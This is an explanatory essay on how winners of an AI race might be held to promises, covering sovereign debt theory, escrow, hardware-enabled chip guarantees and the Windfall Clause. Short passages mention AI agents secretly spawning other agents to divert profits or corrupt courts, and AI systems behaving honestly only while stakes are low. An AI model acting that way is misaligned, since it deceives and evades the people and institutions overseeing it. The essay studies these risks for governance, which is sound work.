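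The defaulter in this model is a country too small to affect the world interest rate. It escapes the consequences of default because plenty of other investors will sell it what its old lenders provided. Similarly, an AI company could stop caring about its partners' goodwill without having a decisive advantage, if its profits replaced its investors' money or its AI systems could do its staff's work.

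Bulow and Rogoff accept that a country can still have reasons to repay. If lenders can seize its foreign assets or obstruct its trade, it can borrow up to the expected value of those penalties, though a good repayment record does not let it borrow more. If a default would set off a trade war, the cost of that war would also support some lending. And if switching lenders is expensive, the country will pay up to the cost of switching to keep the ones it has.

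Some historical evidence supports their view. They cite work from 1987 by Eichengreen, and by Lindert and Morton, which found that countries' past repayment had little to do with their later ability to borrow. In *Why do countries repay their debts?* (2015), republished by the World Economic Forum, they again saw "rather fundamental empirical flaws" in the reputation theory. This suggests that a prospective winner's partners should try to keep control of something the winner cannot get elsewhere, rather than count on its wish to be known as trustworthy.

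### Rewriting the terms

Renegotiation-proofness concerns whether the parties would agree to waive a punishment after one of them has cheated. A party that has grown stronger can also demand better terms when nobody has cheated, and penance does not prevent this.

Suppose two states agree to split a benefit of 10 a year equally, when either could get 3 a year without the agreement. Later, one of them builds powerful AI and could get 7 a year without the agreement, even after any punishment, while the other could get only 1. The stronger state threatens to leave unless it gets more than 5. The agreement still gives the two states 2 more in total than they would get without it. If they share this gain equally, the stronger state gets 8 and the weaker one 2. The weaker state accepts the new terms because 2 is better than 1, so the stronger state can say, more or less truthfully, that it never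 broke its promise.

Debtors do something similar. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff observed that few countries had completely repudiated their debts, but many had repeatedly negotiated lower repayments. In their model, countries with large debts negotiate a partial default with their lenders, and lenders may gain nothing from being able to threaten harsher penalties.

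Miller and Watson also modelled the negotiations, and found that how well off the parties can be depends critically on their relative bargaining power. A pledge from a prospective winner therefore holds only if its punishments are worth carrying out and the winner does not become strong enough to change the terms by threatening to walk away.

### Growing in step

Forethought proposes "iterative growth" as a way for two great powers to share future resources. They would agree on a balance of power and resources and then grow in proportion. If one grew too fast, the other would retaliate. If this worked, neither side could ever demand much better terms, because their relative strength would stay about the same as when they signed.

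Forethought lists three requirements. Each side must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough, both must be patient, and no single violation can be decisive. Observation corresponds to short rounds, and patience to a high δ. The third requirement is easy to underestimate because the condition δ*q* ≥ 1/2 assumes that cheating does not affect *q*.

Suppose that δ and *q* are both 0.9, so that δ*q* is 0.81, and that a winner beyond punishment would take 3 in every later round, which is worth 30 in total. Keeping the agreement is then worth about 24.7 to the leader, and cheating is worth about 24.1. But suppose cheating also lowers the other side's chance of being able to punish in the next round to 0.4, for example because the leader uses the extra computing power to race ahead. Cheating is then worth about 27.4, and the agreement would fail even though it seemed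 to meet the condition easily.

The form of retaliation also matters. Forethought suggests that each side might initially leave the other a way to disable its capabilities, though using it would also harm the side that did so. It cites as a precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union stayed vulnerable to each other. But if retaliating harms the side that does it, that side will be tempted to overlook small violations, much as the partner in the prisoner's dilemma prefers forgiveness to permanent defection. It would be better to require the side that grew too fast to pause, or to hand over computer chips, until the other had caught up, because the other side would then gain from enforcing the rule.

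Forethought admits that balanced growth could be fragile, because a state might secretly build up the technology it needs to break away. Its rival would then discover the violation too late to punish it.

### Agreeing in stages

Forethought also suggests that the two powers could negotiate in stages. An initial deal could cover only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and commit both sides to negotiate again near the end of that period. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Negotiating in stages limits the damage from unwise terms, and states may be more willing to sign a deal that does not bind them forever.

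However, a stronger party can use a new round of talks to rewrite the terms. Forethought acknowledges that the next agreement would reflect any imbalance of power that had developed, and that both sides might race for a better bargaining position as the deadline approached, which could destroy the original deal. Staged agreements are therefore poorly suited to a promise meant to protect the losers of a race.

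Scheduled talks also make it easy to forgive violations. In the first stage of Ray's two-stage example, each party gets 4 if both cooperate, but one that cheats gets 5. In the second, they can settle on an outcome that gives each of them 3 or one that gives each 1. If they could commit to the bad outcome as a punishment, a cheat would gain 1 and later lose 2, so sufficiently patient parties would cooperate. But in the second stage both prefer 3 to 1 whatever happened before, so they choose the good outcome, and the threat doesn't deter cheating. A staged agreement about AI could avoid this problem by giving a violator a smaller share in the next stage and the other side a larger one. That works only if the violation hasn't made the violator strong enough to refuse the smaller share.

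### How quickly rivals must find out

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) try to explain why in *Racing to Ruin*.

In one model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop. As long as either continues, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that has stopped still earns money from its existing technology, but earns less as its rival pulls ahead. When the danger is large compared with the extra profit from continuing, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but not otherwise.

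If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they never go beyond a certain level of technology. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop as well. If news travels slowly, the first to stop falls behind, and it remains exposed to the disaster until its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news is slow enough, racing forever is self-enforcing. Neither firm gains by stopping first, and the disaster is certain to happen eventually. (The firms might still manage to stop together, but nothing guarantees it.)

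In the worked example, the disaster takes one unit of time to arrive on average while the race continues. Racing forever is self-enforcing only if firms take more than 15 units on average to notice that a rival has stopped. The threshold is this high because a safe future is worth so much more than the race that even a small chance of the rival noticing in time makes stopping worthwhile. Firms need faster news to be willing to stop if continuing is more profitable, if they are less patient or if the technology is less dangerous. When monitoring is fast enough, and under some further conditions, both firms always stop eventually. Each still prefers that the other stop first, so they overshoot the safe level by an amount that is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

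If the firms distrust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring can also make things worse. Suppose each thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational and a 92% chance that it will never stop. If the average monitoring delay is more than about 2.3 units, the firms can still stop together at the start. With a shorter delay, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops and the race always ends in disaster. Stopping first and waiting for the other to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units.

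Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that has stopped cannot start again, because it would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. A company that has only promised to pause still has both. It could resume in secret and gain a lead before its rivals noticed, so it would be tempted to cheat in every round. Fudenberg and Koh leave that problem to future work.

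## Collateral, staged delivery and steps that cannot be undone

Once a winner's partners can no longer punish it, only arrangements made before its victory can hold it to its promises. Lenders face a mild form of this problem, since a borrower already has their money. They take collateral to make default expensive, and they collect instalments so that the borrower has less left to default on over time. But lenders can also rely on courts and police that are stronger than any borrower, and an AI race may leave no one stronger than the winner.

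### Assets in escrow

In an escrow, an independent third party holds assets for the parties to an agreement. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place money, other assets or computing power in escrow, and forfeit them if it broke a promise of restraint. It would then lose something by reneging even if voters and foreign governments did not want to punish it. As with any penalty, the deposit has to be worth at least as much to the winner as what it would gain by reneging.

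Deciding when to return the winner's deposit is hard. If the agreement sets a date, the winner can wait until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest's most promising answer is a deposit that never has to be returned, because its owner can use it where it is. A state could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run its models on them remotely. If it reneged, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the custodian could return the deposit a fixed time after the winner's AI reached some milestone, which would at least give rivals a relatively safe period to catch up or negotiate.

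The size of the deposit is a harder problem. Suppose a state deposits 5% of its annual output, and AI then makes its economy a hundred times larger, so that the deposit is worth only 0.05% of annual output. If domination would gain the state a tenth of its new annual output, a deposit large enough to offset that gain would have been ten times its annual output before the boom.

Patell and Guest mention two possible remedies. One is to deposit things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. These might keep their value as the economy grows, but a government that would give up domination to save its national treasures is probably not much of a threat. The other is to increase the deposit over time, but each top-up is itself a promise. If the economy grows tenfold between top-ups, a 5% deposit will have shrunk to 0.5% by the time the next payment is due, and a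 state that means to renege will skip that payment.

Chips kept abroad partly solve this, because they become more valuable as the AI that runs on them becomes more useful. A state with 30% of its chips abroad still risks losing that share of them as it gets richer. But if it doubles its total stock by building chips at home, the share at risk falls to 15%.

A winner might also take its deposit back by force. If the deposit is worth 100 and reneging would gain the winner 60, a chance of recovery above 40% makes reneging worthwhile. Patell and Guest point out that the custodian could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack on a rival, so the winner would have to attack the custodian and the rival at once. The custodian could do this without an army, but it would have to survive long enough to act and be willing to do so. The winner could offer it a share of the gains to do nothing.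 Letting the custodian keep a forfeited deposit would give it more reason to act, but also a reason to invent a violation.

Escrow is even less suited to a company that promises to share the wealth it will gain by winning because, as Forethought observes, the company can't put wealth it doesn't have yet into escrow.

### Delivering early

Partners can also collect part of what they were promised before the company wins, so that it has less left to withhold. In the earlier example, where a winning company would lose 50 by sharing its gains and 5 by reneging, delivering 45 before victory would leave it no reason to withhold the rest. The partners could also give their help in stages, sending more chips or money only after each delivery, which would require no power over the company beyond the ability to stop helping.

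The company had a 30% chance of winning, so its promise cost it only 15 on average, but delivering 45 in advance would cost it the full 45 even if it lost. That is more than the 20 that the partners' help is worth, so it would refuse the deal. Most of the wealth it promised to share also won't exist before it wins.

Early delivery is therefore better suited to things that a leader already has and can share without giving up much, such as its current models. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how a state could do this with specially secured AI chips. The leader would put its model on another state's chips, where the recipient could use it privately but not copy it, and the leader could not take it back. The recipient would have access for as long as it kept the chips. But the model would soon be outdated, and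 a state relying on a year-old model might be helpless against a current one.

### Handing over ownership and control

Giving partners shares in the company avoids the expense of early delivery. If the shares will be worth 50 after a victory and nothing otherwise, the company gives up 15 on average, as it did with the promise. But to renege, it now has to take away something its partners own. This is an improvement as long as somebody stronger than the company protects the partners' property.

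Nobody protects property between states in this way, so a state has to give up some of its physical ability to act alone. Aarne and Petrie discuss a system of operating licences that would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing power. This veto would mainly give states that had fallen behind some leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology, and Aarne and Petrie don't expect it to be used regularly. States could also move all frontier AI development into one international project. Forethought suggests that rival powers could merge functions they both perform, as European states did with trade policy and currency, until each depended on the other.

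A veto fails if the leader can obtain chips without the lock, or if the leader gains a decisive advantage before anyone uses the veto. Its holders could also use it for extortion, which is one reason a leader would be reluctant to grant it.

Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a narrower guarantee, such as a promise not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. The leader could then keep the rest of its advantage. But unforeseen weapons might become possible when the other states are too far behind to object. Those states may do better to demand a balance of power while they still have military and economic leverage.

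### What a contract is worth after victory

Companies could write their promises into contracts, but nobody knows what the world will look like when those contracts come due. O'Keefe (2019), in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, proposes that the parties leave some decisions until later and bind themselves now to how those decisions will be made. The report surveys five legal tools for this:

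- An option keeps an offer open, so that its holder can decide later whether to accept.
- Impossibility doctrines release a party if events destroy a basic assumption of the agreement.
- Standards, such as a duty to use "best efforts", set a general requirement without listing every action.
- Renegotiation clauses require the parties to discuss new terms in certain circumstances.
- Third parties, such as arbitrators, settle what the agreement requires.

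A winner might invoke the impossibility doctrines to escape its promise, arguing that powerful AI had changed everything, but this would be difficult. In a standard illustration from American law, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a flat rate. The Suez Canal then closes and the voyage grows from 10,000 to 13,000 miles, but the shipowner still has to complete it at the agreed price. Under treaty law, the parties must also not have foreseen the change, and a winner could hardly call powerful AI unforeseen if its promise was about powerful AI. O'Keefe quotes a legal scholar who found that no state had ever won a court case by invoking such a change.

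A promise of shared deliberation has a different weakness, because it resembles a duty to renegotiate. An arbitration tribunal held in 1982 that "an obligation to negotiate is not an obligation to agree". An American court refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on renewing a contract, because the court had no objective way to measure those efforts. A court would probably have the same trouble with a promise to deliberate about the large questions of value, unless the contract specified who would take part, when they would start and how they would decide.

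O'Keefe suggests a term requiring a side that has grown much stronger by the time of a renegotiation to pay heavily if the talks fail. A percentage of the winner's wealth would work better than a fixed payment, which, like a deposit in escrow, would matter less as the winner grew.

O'Keefe notes that the decisions of experts and dispute boards are not self-enforcing, and that parties usually need a further court judgment or arbitral award to enforce them. Arbitral awards are backed by an international treaty and national statutes, but they still depend on courts that can seize the losing party's assets. A state that wins the AI race can repeal the statutes or ignore the courts. A company normally can't do either while its government remains stronger than it is, so contracts are much more useful against companies than against states.

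Even a company that remains subject to the courts may be able to evade them. In a later post, *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe imagines two AI firms that agree to split their profits. One firm's AI agent could secretly create another agent that earned money elsewhere and mailed cheques directly to the firm's shareholders. The money might never pass through the firm, so its partner would struggle to claim a share. The AI agent could also corrupt the legal process.

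O'Keefe proposes that both firms use only advanced AI agents that obey the law, instruct them to treat the contract as binding, and let a neutral party inspect them. In a dispute, neither firm could use AI to its advantage unless the other had free and equal access to the same technology. O'Keefe thinks these terms would probably not be watertight but would give the firms much greater assurance. The terms don't help if the winner can change the law that its AI systems obey.

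### Penalties that nobody has to impose

An automatic penalty takes effect even if the wronged party would rather forgive or has become too weak to retaliate. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts the power to a country's main military data centres when it detects that the country has launched a first strike.

They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported serious violations, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends on the Council could not block the sanctions. But the sanctions relied on other countries to restrict their dealings with Iran, which would be a weak threat against a state that no longer needed to deal with them.

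The power switch would still hurt such a state unless the state had disabled it first, so rivals would need some way to check that the switch still worked. They would also have a reason to trigger it with fake evidence of a first strike, which could shut down the data centres of a country that had kept its promise.

The penalty could also be triggered by accident. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems could make binding agreements, cites the Cold War, when unusual weather and other unforeseen details nearly caused mistaken launches of nuclear weapons. If a device has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 26%. States will therefore want a penalty that is mild or can be cancelled. But a mild penalty may not deter a winner, and a winner might find a way to cancel a severe one.

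Automatic devices also need a simple trigger. Sensors may be able to detect a missile launch, but not whether a winner has filled a supposedly shared deliberation with its own supporters.

### AI systems that carry out the terms

An AI system might be able to judge more complicated violations, or refuse to take part in them. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that would make it difficult or impossible for a state to dominate its rivals later. For example, a state could build AI systems that cannot design overwhelming weapons, or that refuse to, even if their operators ask. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. A weapon that shuts down outside certain borders would be harder to fool, since it only has to detect its own location.

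*Mind The Gap* (2026) discusses a related proposal by Maas and Olasunkanmi for AI agents that generally follow instructions loyally but refuse to violate a particular treaty. Before acting, such an agent would use computing time to work out whether the action was legal. Forethought imagines AI systems that could go further and damage their own side if it broke a deal. They could match the damage to the size of the violation, which a crude switch could not do.

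For this to work, rivals would need to know what the winner's AI systems would do, though they would not need military strength. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. Even if they could, rivals would have to inspect every powerful system they knew about and make sure there were no others. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that a commitment based on inspecting a program's code runs into difficulty if the code cannot be fully inspected or can be changed afterwards. Watching how the system behaves is not a full substitute because, as *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues, when the stakes are rising, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later.

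An AI system that nobody can call off is also dangerous. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI systems that can make firm commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and leave people with no recourse when the stakes are high.

### The succession problem

Even if rivals have verified that the winner's AI system works perfectly, the winner can still replace it, and a constraint on the old system does not bind the new one. Patell and Guest discuss this as the problem of succession.

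They suggest that each system could refuse to help build a successor without the same constraint. This would have to work many times in a row. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on the constraint, the chance of it surviving 20 generations would be about 36%. The winner might also be able to build an unconstrained successor without the current system's help. The winner could also misuse technologies the system had invented for harmless purposes, since these would carry no constraint of their own.

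Closing all these gaps would create a constraint that nobody can remove, which would get in the way if people needed to change an AI system's goals after discovering that it was unsafe. Patell and Guest add that the same methods could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. This is especially awkward for shared deliberation, which is meant to keep the large questions open.

Putting the constraint in the chips would avoid some of these difficulties. Aarne and Petrie propose AI chips with a secure processor that blocks forbidden computations. A new model running on the same chips would face the same rules as the old one. The chips would accept new rules only if all or a large proportion of the participating states signed them, so the participants could still correct a mistake together.

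*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a less demanding version, in which owners bind their own chips for a fixed period and can't change their minds during it. They would also agree to renew the commitment before it expired. If a three-year commitment were due for renewal after two years, a refusal to renew would give everyone else a year's warning.

A state could still escape by making chips without the secure processor. Aarne and Petrie argue that this would happen gradually enough to give others a chance to react, and suggest dividing the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make such chips alone. The others must still be strong enough to act on the warning, and they would have less warning if powerful AI made it much faster to build chip factories.

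Patell and Guest report that the technology might take several years to develop. A winner could emerge before it is ready.

### A jointly built enforcer

Rivals might instead create an enforcer stronger than any of them. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could build an impartial military controlled by AI systems that are bound to enforce their agreement. In the past, everyone would have had a strong reason to try to capture such a force, but Forethought hopes that AI controllers designed by both sides could be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

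If this worked, the enforcer would always be stronger than either country, so neither would ever have a decisive advantage. The enforcer would have to keep growing as they did. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a more modest shared system that only checks whether the parties intend to keep their promises. Even this system would need to be far more capable than any of the parties, and they would have to keep giving it resources. A country pulling ahead would have the most to gain by stopping its contributions.

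Upgrading the enforcer also creates a succession problem, because the countries would have to make sure that each new version was still bound by the agreement. A mistake could leave them with an unconstrained army that neither could defeat.

There is little practical experience even with much smaller agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that contracts AI agents negotiate and carry out themselves are largely unexplored.

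### Which features could still bind a winner

Several of these features could still restrain a winner, but each relies on an assumption about the world after its victory.

| Feature | Effect on reneging | What has to remain true |
|---|---|---|
| Chips housed abroad | Makes it more expensive | The winner still needs these chips, and the host can seize or destroy them in time |
| Delivery before victory | Leaves less to gain | What the partners received is still useful |
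| Shares in a company | Requires the company to take its partners' property | A government stronger than the company protects the shareholders |
| Chip rules that no state can change alone | Delays it and gives warning | The winner cannot quickly or secretly replace the chips, and others can still respond |
| A joint enforcer | Makes it nearly impossible | The enforcer stays stronger than the winner and faithful to the agreement |

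The chip rules are particularly attractive to people who want to leave the large questions to shared deliberation. If a winner needs other states' signatures before it can use its chips in new ways, it has to negotiate with them. That would give those states some say in what happens next, but it would not help anyone whose signature isn't required.

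## Agreements made while nobody knows who will win

Escrow, vetoes and joint enforcers all leave the winner worse off, so a state that was sure of winning would have no reason to accept them. A state that might lose could want them for its own protection. Similarly, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract, but only if they sign it before a fire.

### What a guaranteed half is worth

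In an example from Forethought, the United States and China have an even chance of getting a decisive advantage. Whichever gets it will control 10,000 units of resources, and the other will have 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each, regardless of who gets the advantage.

The gamble also yields about 5,000 units on average, so the appeal of the deal depends on how much the states value extra resources. Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, which means that every tenfold increase is worth the same, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Using base-10 logarithms, the utility of 10,000 units is 4 and the utility of 1 unit is 0. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, which is the utility of 100 units. Each state would therefore swap its chance of winning for any guaranteed amount above 100 units, and the deal offers it 5,000.

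An agreement is possible even when one side is more likely to win. If the United States wins with probability *p*, the gamble is worth 4*p* to it and 4(1 − *p*) to China. The utility of 5,000 units is about 3.70, so each country accepts an even split if the gamble is worth at most 3.70 to it. Both accept when *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, they can agree only on an uneven split. If the United States had a 99% chance of winning, it would want at least 91% of everything.

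The result depends heavily on the assumed utility function. If twice the resources are always twice as good (linear utility), the even gamble is worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than a guaranteed 5,000. No other split would make both states better off, because any average gain for one is a loss for the other. Both could then gain only by avoiding the losses from a race or a war. Square-root utility lies between these cases.

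| Utility | Guaranteed amount as good as the even gamble | Highest chance of winning at which a state accepts half |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 | 92% |
| Square root | 2,550 | 70% |
| Linear | 5,000.5 | just under 50% |

Nobody knows which row best describes a government or company that expects to become immensely rich.

### Overconfidence and shifting odds

Forethought assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but rivals may each expect to win. If each believes it has an 80% chance, both would still accept an even split under logarithmic utility but refuse it under square-root utility.

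Beliefs about power also matter in models of political bargaining. In *Agenda-Setter Power Dynamics*, players compromise when they think the proposer is moderately powerful, and reach deadlock when they think the proposer is very strong or very weak. Difficult issues can lead to more compromise, because the players have reasons to avoid learning more. This complicates an AI agreement, because the inspections that would help enforce it could also reveal who is ahead before anyone has signed.

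Forethought argues that waiting reduces the expected gain from a deal, whatever the current odds. It measures the gain as what remains after each state receives just enough to match the value of its gamble. The gain is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 if one state has a 90% chance of winning, and 879 if it has a 99% chance. Suppose the United States now has an 80% chance, which gives a gain of about 8,410, and next year's news will move that chance to either 65% or 95%. The gain would then be about 9,580 or 3,690, or roughly 6,630 on average. The leader may be tempted to hold out for better terms, but the weaker state can offer it a larger share for signing now.

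*Legislative Bargaining with Changing Political Power* finds a similar pattern before elections. Parties always compromise if the election is far enough away, but when it is close they may do nothing for a long time, even though an immediate agreement would be efficient. The policies they adopt can also change how powerful they are. Similarly, the terms of an AI deal about chips or research could decide who wins.

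### Parties that take turns in power

Political parties that alternate in office still have a motive to share after the first victory. *A Theory of Political Compromise*, by Dixit, Grossman and Gul, models two parties and a fixed pie, which the party in power divides as it likes in each period. Because power may change hands, each party may leave the other a share in the hope of similar treatment later. The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), finds that requiring a supermajority, which is supposed to restrain the party in power, can reduce compromise.

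In a simplified version, whether a party shares depends on its chance of losing office. Suppose the pie is 100 a year, utility is the square root of what a party gets, and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the year before. If the parties split the pie equally forever, each gets a total utility of 70.7. If either party ever takes everything, whoever is in power takes everything from then on. A party with a 90% chance of staying in power each year would get 67.9 by grabbing the whole pie, so it shares. With a 95% chance it would get 76.3, and with no chance of losing power it would get 100, so in both cases it grabs.

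*Political Compromise*, a set of lecture notes by Acemoglu (2017), gives a more general result. The more likely a ruling group is to stay in power, the harder it is to sustain efficient sharing, because the other groups have less chance to punish it. Acemoglu disputes the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler who expects to stay in power has good reason to leave people enough to keep producing. He replies that long-lived dictators such as Mobutu and Mugabe seem, if anything, to have been among the most kleptocratic.

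Mark Ramseyer, Tom Ginsburg and Matthew Stephenson have explained independent courts as a form of insurance. A governing party that expects to lose a future election wants judges who will protect it in opposition. Ramseyer contrasted the United States, where parties alternate in power, with Japan, where one party governed for decades and could influence judges through their career prospects. Stephenson compared many countries and found that courts tended to be more independent where parties competed closely. But Maria Popova found that courts were less independent in Ukraine than in Russia, although Ukraine's politics were more competitive. Politicians who fear losing may need a favourable verdict now more than fair judges later. Leaders in a close AI race could likewise put immediate advantage ahead of protections they would want if they lost.

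Even a constitution that both sides wanted can fail if one side becomes too strong. Herschel Grossman argues that parties can settle disputes constitutionally only if no party has too big an advantage in a civil conflict and the dispute is not too important relative to the losses the conflict would cause. A decisive advantage in AI would violate the first condition and probably the second.

### A reason to sign is not a reason to comply

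Parties that alternate in power keep sharing because they don't know who will win the next election. The AI race could end that uncertainty permanently. In Forethought's example, once the winner is known, it can have 10,000 units by reneging or 5,000 by keeping its word. With logarithmic utility, reneging raises its utility only from 3.70 to 4, but even a small gain is reason enough to renege if nobody can impose a penalty. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken their deals in the past.

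An unreliable deal may still be worth signing. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning and intends to keep its word. With the same numbers, it gains from the deal if it thinks there is at least an 8% chance that its rival would also keep its word. But if relying on the deal leads the state to put less effort into the race, so that its own chance of winning falls to 30%, it needs to be about 34% confident that its rival would keep its word.

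Both states might sign while expecting the winner to break the agreement nine times out of ten, so their signing is weak evidence that the winner will comply. Uncertainty about who will win is more useful if it leads them to build strong enforcement before either is too powerful to need it.

### The Windfall Clause

A company can also make a promise while its chance of winning is small. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies sign binding contracts to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits for the benefit of humanity. The amount owed would depend on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the world economy's total output. As with income tax bands, each illustrative rate applies only to the profits within its band.

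| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profits equalled 2% of world output would donate about a tenth of them. Apple's profits in 2018 were only about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

In a shorter paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) estimated the cost of signing. A company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would owe about $488 billion. They put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, assuming the company had a 1% chance of earning that much and would then owe the same amount every year. (Discounting from 2060 at their rate of 10% a year gives about $1.1 billion instead.) In return, the company could immediately benefit from public goodwill, easier recruitment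 and a lower risk that governments would seize its assets.

The obligation costs a company roughly a billion dollars when it signs, but about $4.9 trillion by the time the payments begin. American corporate law gives companies another reason to sign early, because courts judge a donation by its expected cost when the directors agree to it. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that companies will become less willing to sign as their prospects improve, and suggest that signing is evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon.

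### Would a leader stay in?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives companies another reason to sign such a clause. In its model, companies trade safety for speed, and the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. A disaster would leave everyone with nothing. The clause makes winning less valuable compared with losing, so companies compete less fiercely and the leader can be more careful.

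For example, suppose the leader's advantage allows only a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, and that companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents. If they all pledge about 71% of the windfall, the leader chooses complete safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71 of the full prize, even though it gives most of the money away. It therefore has reason to support the clause even after everyone learns it is ahead. But a leader so far ahead that it would choose complete safety anyway would be better off without the clause.

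Bova and colleagues conclude that a clause agreed early is credible because companies will rarely want to withdraw from it during the race. But their model ends before the winner has to pay. In the example, a leader that has won safely could keep the whole prize, worth 1, or pay what it owes and keep 0.71. If its rivals expect it to keep everything, they will race as hard as before, and the gain in safety will disappear. So the clause still needs an outside enforcer, although it gives companies a strong reason to look for one.

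### Loopholes, control and adoption

O'Keefe and colleagues think that careful drafting could stop a company from hiding profits in subsidiaries or paying them out to shareholders before donating. They are less confident that it could restrain a company rich enough to bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the organisations that distribute the money an ownership stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. Both measures depend on a legal system that the company cannot overpower.

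Investors might also prefer companies that had not signed, which would make signatories less likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting companies issue new shares whose claim on windfall profits comes before that of the charities. But a young company could then keep selling such shares until the clause covered hardly any of its profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxes would have more democratic legitimacy than private donations, but doubt that governments will tax windfalls in advance or share the revenue with the rest of the world. They also acknowledge that the clause distributes money but not control over AI. A winner could therefore pay everything it owed and still decide major questions of value on its own.

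No major AI developer seems to have adopted the clause. The nearest example O'Keefe and colleagues describe is OpenAI's former "capped-profit" structure, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. *Towards a Worldwide, Wateright Windfall Clause*, a series of posts on whether the clause would work in other common-law countries, stopped in 2023 when its author turned to other research.

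### An agreement before deployment

Shortly before anyone deploys powerful AI, states could also negotiate about what it may do. Suppose a state learns that a rival will probably be able to deploy such a system within two years. The state could accept this, or try to stop the rival with sanctions, sabotage or military strikes. It could also offer an agreement under which nobody deploys such a system until its developer has shown that it is safe, and then only for purposes on an agreed list.

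States could easily put medical research and clean energy on the list and leave off the promotion of one state's ideology. Other uses are harder to classify. For example, research in fundamental physics and technology for deflecting asteroids could both lead to new weapons. Under the agreement, a small part of the shared deliberation about values would happen earlier, while states other than the eventual winner still had some influence over the answers.

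States could use inspections, advance notice of large training runs and jointly controlled chips to check compliance, but it is unclear whether these would be enough. The leader would also be fairly easy to identify by then, so the agreement would depend less on shared uncertainty and more on the rivals' power to interfere. Threats to use that power could start the conflict that the agreement was meant to prevent.

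### Those left outside

Forethought's basic case for early deals is that they improve the prospects of everyone who signs and hurt nobody else. It compares them with decisions behind a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society before they know their place in it. Forethought admits that this ignorance is only partial in the AI race. A country that already knows it cannot win has no chance of victory to trade, and it gets nothing if the United States and China divide everything between themselves. Forethought can reasonably reply that two centres of power would be better than one, because people could compare them and each could trade with the other.

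An outsider might also win. Suppose the two powers each have a 40% chance of winning and a third competitor, which has signed no agreement, has a 20% chance. With logarithmic utility, an even split between the two powers raises the value of each one's gamble from 40 units to about 910, still far less than the 5,000 each could count on if no outsider could win. Bova and colleagues avoid this problem by having the Windfall Clause take effect only if every competitor signs, which allows any one of them to block it.

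### Deciding before anyone has reflected

Early deals have to come before the long period of learning and reflection that many people want. Forethought distinguishes two kinds of regret about such deals. One is regret over the outcome, as when someone insures a house that never burns down and loses money without having made a mistake. The other is regret over the decision itself. Someone who signs away a share of the stars without understanding what it could be used for may later see that their reasoning was bad from the start. If AI has taken over most paid work, they may also have no way to earn the wealth back.

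The same problem affects bets on moral questions. Forethought describes a hypothetical bet in which one person pays another if extensive reflection by AI systems supports moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts. The recipient is the one who cares more about doing good if such facts exist, and would have more to spend in that case. The bet leaves the moral question open, but it gives both people a financial interest in the answer, and they could come to regret the moral views that led them to bet.

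Forethought proposes several safeguards. People would have to show that they understood a deal before they could sign it. Courts, or an AI model chosen in advance, could cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people knew at the time. Society could also restrict how people use the resources they gain, or limit the share of future resources that anyone can pledge, perhaps to 10%.

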